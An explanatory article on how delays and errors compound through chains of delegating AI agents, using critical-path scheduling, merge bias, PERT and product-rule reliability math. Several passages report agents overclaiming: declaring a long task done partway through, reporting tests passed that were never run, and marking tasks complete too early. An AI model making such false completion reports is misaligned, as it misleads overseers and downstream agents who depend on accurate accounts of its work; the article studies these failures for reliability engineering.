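# How reliability problems compound across chains of delegating AI agents

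## Delegation chains and the project schedules they resemble

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions with tools over many steps. On a programming job, for example, it opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and picks the next action. Because the model chooses each step instead of following a fixed plan, an agent can handle more varied work than ordinary automation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this flexibility often makes agents less reliable and their behaviour harder to interpret.

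Everything an agent reads takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. On a long job, old search results soon crowd out the plan, so developers let agents delegate. An orchestrator agent divides a task, delegates each part to a subagent and combines the results. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Agents form a delegation chain when several handoffs follow one another, so that each agent relies on work or reports from the one before.

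A chain of good agents can still be unreliable. Reid and colleagues list "cascading reliability failures" among the ways groups of agents go wrong. In these failures, one agent's uneven competence spreads through the network and other agents reinforce it. Testing each agent alone cannot rule these failures out.

### What a parent agent sees

The agent that starts a subagent, its parent, usually learns very little about how the subagent did the work. In the developer toolkit from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the parent ordinarily passes down a written prompt and receives the subagent's final message. The searches, file contents and tool results in between stay with the subagent. The toolkit saves the full transcript in a separate file, outside the parent's context. A subagent with editing tools may also change files, which the parent can then open. OpenAI's multi-agent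 service gives the top agent a little more information, in the form of a list of all agents below it with each one's status and last task message.

Research systems work in much the same way. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a design for long web investigations, the main agent submits a brief, gets back a report and cannot see the work in between. The restriction is deliberate, since raw search output would take up space the main agent needs for planning and verification. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, withholds the subagent's reasoning from the orchestrator for the same reason. An orchestrator that read everything would lose most of the benefit of delegating, and delegation already uses more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* puts typical use at 3 to 10 times what a single agent needs for an equivalent task.

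Handoffs lose information in both directions. On the way down, *SearchSwarm*'s subagents search aimlessly or re-investigate facts the main agent has already confirmed when their brief contains only a simple instruction. On the way up, the parent depends on what the subagent includes in its report. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that delegated with agents that did not, on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. On questions the orchestrator could not answer from its own knowledge, delegation sometimes lowered accuracy substantially, while the same model did much better when it used the tools directly. Recurring causes included distorted queries on the way down and information that the agents failed to preserve or use.

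Longer chains make this worse, at least in principle. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, then A reads B's account of C's account. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) warns that errors can also travel down the chain, because agents that carry out any permissible instruction without question will pass a small misunderstanding of the original intent from A to B to C. The paper argues for a new framework and doesn't measure this effect, but the warning fits the distorted queries that Stojanovska and colleagues found in systems with far fewer links.

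### The scale now in use

Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, built a large delegating system in 2026 to write a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design Cursor used after several others failed. A root planner is responsible for the whole assignment and writes no code. It can give part of the work to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes a single task, has no information about the larger system, and sends one document back to the planner that assigned it. The document covers what the worker did, along with its concerns, findings and departures from the plan, so the planner gets more than a bare result, but still only the worker's own account. The system ran for a week without human intervention, made 10 million tool calls and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour. Most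 runs reached several hundred agents at once.

The rewriting of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is a clearer example of a chain. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the developer Jarred Sumner used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. One group of agents worked out how long each piece of data must stay valid in the Rust version. Hundreds of agents then wrote the new files, with two reviewers on each file, and a final loop repaired the program until it compiled and its tests passed. The job took eleven days and produced roughly 750,000 lines of code. A mistake in the first stage could easily have carried over into the files written in the second.

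A chain is defined by whether one agent's work depends on another's, not by how many agents there are. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and they exchanged 2.7 million messages, but they worked as a communicating group rather than a line of delegates. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) uses experiments to distinguish independent work from dependent work. When 45 agents searched software for security flaws, an agent that missed a flaw did not undermine the others' searches. When swarms built a computer game together, the agents' work depended on each other's, and with the older models most proposed changes never made it into the shared code.

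### A release in six tasks

Suppose an orchestrator has to release a piece of software and assigns each of six tasks to a different subagent.

| Task | Hours | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: what the software must do | 2 | – |
| Database: how it stores its data | 3 | Specification |
| Server code: the programs that use the database | 4 | Database |
| Interface: the screens that users see | 5 | Specification |
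| Integration: joining server code and interface | 2 | Server code and interface |
| Testing | 1 | Integration |

These tasks form a dependency network, a diagram with an arrow from each task to those that need its result. Arrows run from the specification to the database and the interface, and from the database to the server code. The server code and the interface both lead to integration, which leads to testing. Networks of this shape are common in practice. In teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, coding agents first settle a shared interface, then write three components in parallel, then run integration tests and release.

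Some products enforce the dependencies between tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature that lets a team of agents share a task list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and that completing a task automatically unblocks the tasks that depend on it.

In project planning, the critical path of such a network is the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest possible finish. Float is how late a task can run without delaying the next task (free float) or the whole project (total float). A buffer is time, budget or capacity that a planner holds in reserve for trouble. Two other terms mainly concern errors. The reach of a task is the number of tasks that depend on it, directly or indirectly, so the specification has a reach of five and testing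 has a reach of zero. A silent error is a wrong result that looks right and raises no alarm.

### Lateness, wrong results and false reports

Three kinds of problem can pass along the arrows, and they behave differently enough that a remedy for one may not help with another.

Lateness is the mildest kind of failure. If the interface agent finishes an hour late, the release date does not move, because integration has to wait for the server code anyway. An hour's delay on the database does push the release back, because that branch has no spare time. The orchestrator can detect either delay because the result has not arrived when due. Enough spare time in the schedule fully absorbs a delay, and the agent that receives a late result can use it as if it had arrived on time.

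Now suppose the specification agent finishes on schedule but misreads the request, and writes that prices exclude tax when the customer wanted tax included. The database, server code and interface all follow the specification, so the integration agent finds that the two halves fit together. The testing agent also tests against the specification, and every test passes. The project finishes on time but delivers the wrong product, even though no agent after the first made a mistake. When a user eventually notices, all six tasks may need rework, and no amount of float would have prevented the error.

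Where an error starts affects how likely it is to be discovered. If the specification had been right and the database agent had stored prices wrongly, the interface agent would still have built its screens from the correct specification, and the mismatch between the two branches would probably have shown up at integration. An error in the specification produces no such mismatch because both branches inherit it.

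Delays and errors also combine differently where branches meet. Integration starts when the later of its two inputs arrives, so a delay in the earlier one may not hold it up. But integration goes wrong if either input is wrong, unless the integration agent notices. Agents do sometimes notice errors. Lin found that when Cursor stopped requiring perfect code before every commit, other agents soon repaired the errors that got in, and the error rate stayed small and steady. But Lin's examples are typing mistakes and changes to the way one part of a program calls another, which tend to break something visibly, while a misread requirement does not.

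A false report on the state of the work can hide either lateness or a wrong result. *A harness for every task* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one common form, in which an agent stops partway through a long task and declares it done, having dealt with, say, 35 of the 50 items in a security review. If the interface agent did this with its screens, nobody would know until integration that the missing ones were late. If the server agent reported that its tests had passed when it had never run them, the report would hide any faults the tests might have found. One of the models that Lin tried first kept declaring success while far from finished. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) records a similar remark from Clement Pang, whose orchestration tool now prompts models when a finished task has unlocked new tasks. These are engineers' recollections, so they show that agents make premature claims but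 not how often they do so.

An overclaim is a report of work or completion that the agent's own records contradict. A parent agent can also be misled without an overclaim. Mastra, which makes software for building agents, warns that when a subagent stops in the middle of its tool use, the parent can mistake the empty text it returns for a successful delegation that found nothing. Anthropic's toolkit guards against some such cases by marking a run as partial when it hits its limit on turns. The toolkit can do this because it ends the run itself, so the guard does not catch a subagent that stops of its own accord and writes a confident summary.

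The shared task list in Claude Code shows why agents' reports matter. Marking a task complete releases the tasks that depend on it, so if an agent does this too early, the next agent builds on unfinished work. Users can install a script that checks a task before the mark takes effect, but they have to write it themselves. Anthropic warns that agents also sometimes fail to mark finished work as complete, which needlessly blocks the tasks that depend on it.

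### How far scheduling research carries over

The parts of scheduling research that deal with waiting apply to agents almost unchanged, since they depend only on which tasks depend on which and how long each takes, regardless of who does the work. Engineers already use them for agents. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) calls critical-path methods standard tools for dependent tasks. It uses a dependency graph to divide programming work among agents, and reports finishing up to 2.1 times faster with more tests passed. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the critical path for a network of agent calls and observes that calls off that path do not affect the total time, although every call adds to the cost.

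Correctness follows neither rule. The interface lies off the critical path, so a planner who cared only about the finish date would watch it less closely than the server code, but an error in either one ruins the release. Reach is a somewhat better guide to where an error would do damage, though not to where errors are likely. Research on agents has begun to trace errors separately from time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reconstructs how a deviation moves from the agent that produced a piece of information to the agents that used it, and cautions that the start of this path may not be the error that decided the failure.

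Project planners also assume that a task reported as finished is finished. A schedule's uncertainty is about when a task will end. Human contractors misreport their progress too, so this assumption was never entirely safe, but an orchestrator often has only an agent's final message to go on. Float and buffers measure how much delay a plan can absorb, not the chance that a task marked complete is complete or that its result is right. Evidence on those questions has to come from experiments on agents.

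Even the arrows may be wrong, because in many systems an agent draws them. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), which proposes running agents from a fixed task graph, acknowledges as a limitation that if the model leaves out a dependency, the mistake spreads to several parallel tasks, whereas an agent working one step at a time might correct it at the next step. In the six-task release, suppose the model missed that the server code depends on the database and drew its arrow straight from the specification. The server agent would then start three hours early and guess how the data will look, and the project would appear to be ahead of schedule for those three hours.

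## How delay spreads through a network of dependent tasks

Project planners use the critical path method to find how late each task can run without delaying the whole project. For the six-task release, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Calculating the critical path

The forward pass works from the start of the project to the end and finds the earliest time at which each task can start and finish. A task can start once the last of its predecessors (the tasks it depends on) has finished:

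start of a task = latest finish among its predecessors

finish of a task = start + duration

The specification depends on no other task, so it runs from hour 0 to 2. The database runs from hour 2 to 5, and the server code from 5 to 9. The interface also starts at hour 2 and finishes at 7. Integration needs both the server code and the interface, so it runs from hour 9 to 11, and testing finishes at 12.

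The backward pass starts from hour 12 and finds how late each task can finish without delaying the release. Testing has to start by hour 11, so integration has to finish by then and start by hour 9. The server code and the interface therefore both have to finish by hour 9. The specification has to finish by hour 2 because the database has to start then, even though the interface, which also depends on the specification, could start as late as hour 4. A task's total float is the gap between its earliest and latest finish.

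| Task | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Total float (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Database | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Server code | 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Interface | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Integration | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Testing | 11 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The five tasks with no float form the critical path. If the interface runs 3 hours late, it finishes at hour 10 instead of 7. Its float absorbs two of those hours, so integration starts one hour late and the release comes at hour 13.

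Tasks done in sequence share their float. *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, therefore warns planners against treating float as a reserve. Suppose the orchestrator splits the interface into 2 hours of design and 3 hours of building. Each task has 2 hours of total float, but these are the same 2 hours. If the design agent uses them, the building agent has none. The design has no free float, because any delay to it delays the start of building, even when the release date is safe.

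The calculation also depends on having the right arrows. Without the arrow from the database to the server code, the forward pass would put the release at hour 10 and the interface on the critical path. The database would appear to have 5 hours of float when it has none. Auditors find the same fault in human schedules. GAO's *Common Barriers to Valid Float* explains that missing links can create unrealistic free float, and advises planners to be suspicious of large values.

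*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* tests this part of scheduling theory on agents. It uses a forward and a backward pass to find the longest path through each agent call, then divides that path's length by the total running time. For the interface in the release, the result would be 10 hours divided by 12, or 0.83. During training, the system penalises each call for slowness in proportion to this number, so calls on the critical path get the full penalty and calls on paths nearly as long get most of it. A separate component ends a run early when further calls look redundant. On four sets of mathematics, programming and knowledge questions, the system cut running time by more than half compared with other learned designs, at similar or better accuracy. On school mathematics problems, it took about 12 seconds on average, compared with 32 seconds for the fastest of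 the other designs. These jobs are very short, and early stopping accounts for some of the gain.

The method leaves out the extra work that running tasks in parallel creates. One agent doing all six tasks in sequence would need 17 hours, so the network saves at most 5 hours. *SquidAgent* (2026) notes that parallel agents often fall short of the expected speedup, and can even be slower than agents working in sequence, because they repeat each other's exploration and then have to reconcile their results. Its scheduler runs tasks in parallel only when it estimates that doing so will lower the total cost. In the release, 5 hours of extra exploration and reconciliation on the critical path would cancel the saving.

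### How much of a delay passes on

Once work has started, the useful question is how far a particular delay will travel. Vazquez (2022), in *Tropical approximation to finish time of activity networks*, gives a rule that can be applied task by task. Each arrow has a gap, the planned time between one task's finish and the next task's start. A task's free float is the smallest gap on the arrows leaving it. Then:

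delay passed along an arrow = delay of the earlier task − gap, or zero if the gap is larger

delay of a task = largest delay passed to it + its own overrun

When tasks run one after another, their delays add up. If the database runs 1 hour over and the server code 2 hours over, integration starts 3 hours late. Where branches meet, only the largest delay that reaches the next task holds it up. If the database runs 1 hour over and the interface 3 hours over, both branches finish 1 hour after integration was due to start, so integration starts 1 hour late, not 2.

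The effect of an outside disruption also depends on its timing. Vazquez points out that bad weather during a task adds to any delay the task has inherited, while bad weather before the task starts overlaps with the wait for late predecessors. Similarly, an outage at a model provider should add to an agent's delay if it happens during the agent's task, but not if the agent would have been waiting anyway.

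Under this rule a delay can shrink on its way through the network but can't grow by itself, though real delays sometimes do. Vazquez allows for cases in which starting late makes a task take longer, and says the method would fail if they were common. For instance, an agent that misses its slot on a shared test machine might have to wait much longer than it was originally delayed. In records from a $1.86 billion infrastructure project, delays passed from one task to the next more often than the free float in the plan implied, which also suggests that the rule underestimates how often delays spread. Missing arrows of the kind GAO describes could explain part of the difference.

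Some tasks never finish, which delays the tasks that depend on them indefinitely. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a scheduler that retries a failed task a limited number of times, then stops every task that strictly depends on it and lets the other branches continue. If the database agent failed permanently, the interface agent could still finish its screens, but integration would never start.

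Construction delays range from days to years. When delays have a heavy tail, with rare values far larger than the typical one, a large total is mainly due to one large delay. Vazquez (2022), in *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance*, uses this to justify a shortcut: follow each original delay through the network separately and keep only the largest result. The shortcut is a rough approximation. When Vazquez's paper on finish times tried both methods on real construction schedules, adding the delays gave forecasts about 1.6 times as large as keeping the largest. Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, found that the spread of task durations mattered more to a good estimate of project delay than the distribution of float. An orchestrator that has precise figures for the float in its plan, but only a typical duration for each subagent, may therefore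 lack the information that matters more for estimating delay.

### Why merging branches make plans too optimistic

The forward pass treats task durations as known. When they are uncertain, it gives a finish date that is too early, and the error arises where branches merge.

Suppose ten subagents work in parallel and a final agent needs all ten results. Each subagent is 90% likely to be on time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are on time is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The final agent would therefore start late about two times out of three, and a manager who looked at only one branch would underestimate that risk. For the final agent to have a 90% chance of starting on time, each subagent would have to be on time about 99% of the time.

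A milestone that depends on several paths is usually more likely to be late than any one of them, an effect planners call merge bias. In an example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two test paths each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the milestone that follows them has a 36% chance. Adding a third path lowers that to 22%. The same guidance describes a US Coast Guard ship's 2011 schedule, which had 3,920 activities remaining. Its most worrying milestone had 57 converging predecessors and was already 5 days behind, yet a programme review two months earlier had listed only one risk. GAO doesn't give the odds for each predecessor, but if each had independently had a 99% chance of being on time, the milestone would have had a 56% chance.

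Independence is a strong assumption for agents, because ten subagents that use the same model through the same provider may all slow down together. If their delays tend to coincide, the chance that all ten are on time is higher than 35%, and it reaches 90% if all ten are always late on the same occasions. But the bad runs then get worse, because every branch is late at once.

Merge bias can also make a plan built on average durations too optimistic. Say the interface takes 2 hours half the time and 8 hours the other half, so its average is still 5. When it takes 2 hours, integration still has to wait for the server code, and the release comes at hour 12. When it takes 8, the release comes at hour 13. The average is 12.5 hours, but the plan gives 12, because finishing a side branch early doesn't bring the release forward and so can't offset the delay when it finishes late.

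This flaw was noticed early in the history of project planning. In the late 1950s the US Navy developed PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, to manage work on the Polaris missile. PERT treats durations as uncertain, but in practice its users replaced each one with its average and then looked for the longest path. *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling* (Möhring, 2012) describes how the mathematician Ray Fulkerson noticed that any error in the result is an underestimate of the project's expected duration.

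PERT finds the path with the longest average length and uses that average as its estimate for the project. In any run, the project lasts as long as whichever path turns out longest, so it lasts at least as long as that path. The project's average length therefore can't be less than PERT's estimate, and the two are equal only if the same path is the longest every time. The gap can be large, as in Möhring's example of parallel jobs that each take anything from 0 to 2 days, with all durations equally likely. PERT gives 1 day however many jobs there are. With eight jobs, the chance of finishing within a day is 1 in 256, and the average is nearly 1.8 days.

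Fulkerson's *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (1962) offered a better estimate that still never exceeds the true average, and another RAND paper, *Another Estimate of Expected Critical Path Length in PERT Networks*, narrowed the gap further but required more calculation. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* found the same bias in a real project, whose manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time very good when they were very poor. The bias is worst when several parallel paths have similar average lengths and vary a lot, conditions that roughly hold when an orchestrator divides a job into equal parts for identical agents. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* adds that PERT can also identify the wrong path as critical.

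An exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so planners simulate the project. They draw a random duration for every task, run the forward pass, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often the project finishes by a given date. GAO recommends the method, partly because it shows how much reserve a schedule needs. An orchestrator could do the same in seconds if it had records of how long its subagents take, including the rare runs that go badly wrong.

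### What the records of engineering projects show

The arithmetic so far holds for any network with the same pattern of dependencies. How far delays travel in practice has to be measured, and the best evidence comes from construction and engineering. *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering projects* (Santolini, Ellinas and Nicolaides, 2021) studied the schedules of 14 projects, which ranged from a few hundred tasks to tens of thousands. For each task, it recorded the difference between the actual and planned duration as a deviation, whether the task ran long or short.

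Deviations from plan clustered in 11 of the 14 projects, where tasks that deviated had a larger share of deviating predecessors than tasks that ran to plan. The size of a task's deviation was also correlated with the sizes of deviations up to four tasks downstream. To see how much of this could be chance, Santolini and colleagues shuffled the deviations among each network's completed tasks without changing the network. Beyond four steps, the real correlations looked no different from the shuffled ones.

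They then counted each connected group of deviating tasks as a cascade. Shuffled deviations also formed groups, but large groups were more common in the real data. An exponent measures how quickly cascades become rarer as they get larger. At an exponent of 1, cascades ten times as large are a tenth as common, while at 0.5 they are about a third as common. The real projects had exponents between 0.5 and 1.2, compared with 0.9 to 2.4 after shuffling.

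Projects with more extensive cascades also performed worse, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between the exponent and the share of tasks that overran. In the worst projects, the largest deviations tended to fall on tasks with high reach, and in the best projects on tasks with low reach. Across the 14 projects, this pattern had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the share of tasks that overran. A task's number of direct neighbours was much less closely related to performance, and that relationship could have been due to chance.

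The study measured whether neighbouring tasks both took unexpected amounts of time. This doesn't show that delays spread through the network, because one task need not have caused the other's trouble. The study also did not measure the lateness that the delay rule describes, since a task that starts a month late because of its predecessor and then takes exactly as long as planned has a deviation of zero. "Performance" here means the share of tasks that overran, not how late the project finished.

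Neighbouring tasks could go wrong together because they are alike. *Activity delay patterns in project networks* (Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 100,000 delayed tasks from 180 construction schedules. Overruns grew roughly in proportion to planned duration, and also depended on the number of direct dependencies and the kind of work, judged from the words in a task's name. Words such as "piping" and "excavation" were associated with long delays. Two excavation tasks in a row may both overrun because the ground is wet, with no delay passing between them. Shuffling breaks up this resemblance along with any real transmission, so a result that beats the shuffled baseline could come from either or both.

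How late a task starts is a cleaner measure of inherited lateness. Pozzana, Ellinas and colleagues (2020), in *Spreading of performance fluctuations on real-world project networks*, used it to study four projects: a highway, a data centre, a wind farm and a power network. Most tasks started on time or early, and only the wind farm recorded delays of more than a few days. The paper proposed a new measure of a task's vulnerability, based on how many tasks lie upstream and downstream, and compared it with seven simpler ones, including reach. The new measure was the most informative about start times in three projects and the third most informative in the fourth. This is mild evidence against relying on reach alone, though the data are more informative about which tasks start early than about which start late.

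Much of this research has ties to Nodes & Links, a company that sells software for analysing construction schedules. Everyone who wrote the paper on start times worked there. The company also paid the salary of one of Santolini's co-authors, Christos Ellinas, who collected the data. Santolini and colleagues declare no competing interests and state that the company had no further role in the study. Still, the company would benefit if managers came to believe that ordinary critical-path planning is not enough, as several of these papers argue.

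### Large networks and the percolation threshold

The most ambitious of them is *Activity networks determine project performance* (2022), by Vazquez and others at Nodes & Links. It covers 323 schedules, taken at different stages of 77 construction projects with a total budget of more than $10 billion.

In the six-task release, five of the six tasks are critical, but the share is much smaller in larger schedules. Across the 323 schedules, it fell roughly as the number of tasks raised to the power −0.79. By that formula, a schedule with ten times as many tasks has only about 1.6 times as many critical ones, so the critical share is about a sixth as large. A manager who watches only the critical path of a very large project is therefore watching a small fraction of its tasks.

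The paper explains the decline with a simple model of how schedules grow. Planners pick a task and either split it into two steps in sequence or duplicate it as two tasks in parallel. Only a split on the critical path makes that path longer, so the more often planners duplicate, the faster the critical share falls. In the model, the exponent can't exceed the probability of duplication, which the paper estimates at 0.1 to 0.5 for real projects. The measured exponent is 0.79, well above that range. The model seems to predict the direction of the effect correctly but can't explain its size.

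The paper's main claim uses percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies when small local connections join up across a whole network. If a late task has k successors on average and delays each one with probability p, it makes p × k others late on average. Cascades tend to die out when p × k is below 1 but can keep growing until they reach the end of the project when it is above 1, so the threshold is p = 1/k. In a defence project with 1.69 successors per task, for example, a late task would have to delay more than 59% of its successors on average for cascades to keep growing.

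The schedules appeared to fit the threshold. Below it, fewer than 1% of tasks were delayed by more than their total float. Above it, the share rose to as much as 15%, although some projects stayed under 1%. An alternative measure based on p and the number of critical tasks showed no relation to the share of such delays. *Local network growth* (2026), which describes this result, says that distance from the threshold is what really controls project delay.

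That claim is too strong, because nobody observed delays passing from one task to the next. The paper estimated p as the fraction of arrows on which the earlier task's delay was larger than the gap, then compared it with the fraction of tasks whose delay was larger than their total float. Both fractions rise whenever delays are large or float is short, so some of the agreement follows from the definitions. The threshold formula also assumes that tasks with many predecessors are no more likely than others to have many successors. In the 14 projects of Santolini and colleagues, they were more likely on average, which would lower the threshold. In a schedule of 10,000 tasks, "fewer than 1%" could still mean 99 tasks, each late enough to move the finish date. The schedules are not public, so outsiders can't easily settle these points.

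The theory is most useful for delegation chains with hundreds of agents and many parallel branches. In a short chain without float, every delay reaches the end, so there is no threshold. This research covers only human projects and includes no test of whether cascades among agents have a threshold.

### Using reach to decide where to watch

A task's reach is the largest number of other tasks that its delay can affect. The table compares each task's reach with what happens in the release if only that task runs 3 hours over.

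| Task | Reach | Tasks that start late | Delay to the release (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Database | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Server code | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Interface | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Integration | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Testing | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Santolini and colleagues recommend checking high-reach tasks more often and dealing with their delays first. In the release, that means watching the specification most closely, then the database. But the server code and the interface have the same reach, even though an hour's delay in one makes the release an hour late and an hour's delay in the other doesn't affect it. Testing has no reach and can still make the release 3 hours late. To predict lateness, an orchestrator needs to look at float as well as reach.

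A simulation of the same defence project gave broadly similar results. In *Modelling project failure and its mitigation in a time-stamped network*, Ellinas and Masuda (2018) modelled failures spreading through the project's 723 tasks, assuming that a failure is less likely to pass between two tasks when the gap between them is longer. After each initial failure, they postponed some of the downstream tasks to widen the gaps, and compared six ways of choosing which to postpone first. When they could postpone only some of the tasks, ordering them by start date usually worked best. When they could postpone all of them, ordering by end date usually worked best, and even a random order beat ordering by reach. The simulation tested ways to contain a failure that had already happened, so reach may still be a sensible guide to which tasks to watch beforehand.

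The best reason to watch high-reach tasks is that they usually come early, while there is still time to act. If the orchestrator learns at hour 2 that the specification will be 3 hours late, it can divide the server code between two agents or drop a feature. If it learns at hour 12 that testing needs another 3 hours, it can only wait or release untested software.

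## How small failure rates multiply over many steps

If ten subagents each have a 90% chance of finishing on time, all ten finish on time only about a third of the time. Correctness multiplies the same way, but the effect is worse because schedule float can't absorb a wrong result. Suppose each subagent in the six-task release gets its task right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody catches them, all six tasks are right in 74% of releases (0.95^6).

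### The product rule

If a job has n steps and each is right with probability p, then:

chance that every step is right = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

At 95% per step, a job of 20 steps comes out right 36% of the time.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Small gains in per-step accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that is right on 99% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that is right on 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693. On a test made of single steps, the same improvement would be only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short-task benchmarks can create a false impression of slowing progress for this reason.

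The rule gives a job's success rate only if steps fail independently, all steps are equally hard, any error ruins the job and nobody repairs errors. Real runs usually break all four assumptions, which can make the actual success rate higher or lower than the rule's estimate.

Calculating an upper limit on the failure rate doesn't require the steps to be independent. The chance that every step is right equals the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on. The product rule uses the same p for each of these conditional chances. If each is at least p, the chance of a flawless run is at least pⁿ, so the failure rate is at most 1 − pⁿ. Harmless errors and repairs lower the failure rate further. But if steps get harder as the job goes on, some conditional chances drop below p and the failure rate can exceed 1 − pⁿ.

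If each of 20 steps fails 5% of the time, the share of runs with at least one error depends on how the errors are distributed. It could be as low as 5%, if all the errors fall in the same runs, or as high as 100%, if every run has exactly one. If errors are independent, it is 64%. Agents that share a model may well have correlated errors (errors that tend to occur together), which would put the true figure below 64%.

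Unequal difficulty can also make the job success rate higher or lower than the average step success rate implies. If 19 steps of a 20-step job always succeed and one always fails, the average is 95% but the job never succeeds. If half of all jobs are easy, with every step certain to succeed, and half are hard, with 90% success per step, the average is again 95%, but 56% of 20-step jobs succeed, compared with 36% if every step had a 95% chance.

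### What changes when agents repair errors

Agents that run their own code and read the error messages often mend what they have broken. A simple model of this needs two numbers. At each step, a correct state of the work becomes wrong with probability h, and a wrong state becomes correct with probability r. The share of runs in a correct state then changes as follows:

next correct share = correct share × (1 − h) + wrong share × r

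The share stops changing when as many runs go wrong as come right, which happens when:

correct share = r ÷ (r + h)

If each step has a 5% chance of making correct work wrong (h = 0.05) and a 20% chance of correcting wrong work (r = 0.20), the share of work that is correct settles at 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80%. Work stays correct for 20 steps on average and wrong for 5, so it is correct for about 20 of every 25 steps. The product rule with the same h predicts that the share falls to zero, because it leaves out correction.

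The product rule gives the chance that no step went wrong, while the repair model gives the chance that the work is right at the end. If users see a program only once it is finished, the final result is usually what matters. But when an agent sends emails or deletes files along the way, avoiding errors at each step matters too, because a mistake may do damage before anyone fixes it.

The correct share stays high only if r does. If r is 0.05, the correct share settles at 50%, and at 0.01 it settles at 17%. Errors are also likely to get harder to repair over time. An agent can easily fix a wrong column name while it is still writing the database, but once the server code and the tests use the same name, the name no longer looks wrong.

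Suppose an error has a 20% chance of being corrected at the next step, 10% at the step after that, and so on, halving each time. About 65% of errors are then never corrected, because the chances shrink too quickly to make eventual correction certain. Every run eventually picks up a permanent error, so the share of correct runs again falls to zero, but more slowly.

| Steps | No repair | Repair stays at 20% | Repair halves each step |
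|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 85% | 82% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 80% | 4% |

After five steps the two kinds of repair are hard to tell apart, so a short trial gives little evidence of which one a system has. Lin reported a steady error rate from Cursor's week-long runs, which fits the middle column, though Lin's examples were mostly errors that visibly break something. A misread specification is at the other extreme, with r close to zero from the start.

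### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has the most widely used data on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task, not the time the agent runs.

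Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed treating this horizon as a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Under this model, an agent has the same small chance of failing for every minute the task would take a human. This is the product rule with each minute as a step. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

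Ord's curve fitted METR's early results roughly as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. On Ord's curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR's figures were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Such poor recovery would mean a low r in the repair model.

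Human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If their failure rate had been constant, their success rate at 12 hours would have been below 1%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for 6 hours.) The slower decline may be because people are better at fixing failed subtasks. But the data combine people of different ability, and Ord points out that a mixed group's success rate falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict, even if each person's failure rate is constant.

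A mixture of tasks has the same effect on the curves for agents. In the example of easy and hard jobs, 44% of 20-step jobs fail. Extending the jobs to 40 steps makes only about a tenth of the successful ones fail, because nearly all of them are easy. The failure rate per step therefore seems to drop as jobs get longer, even though it is constant within each job.

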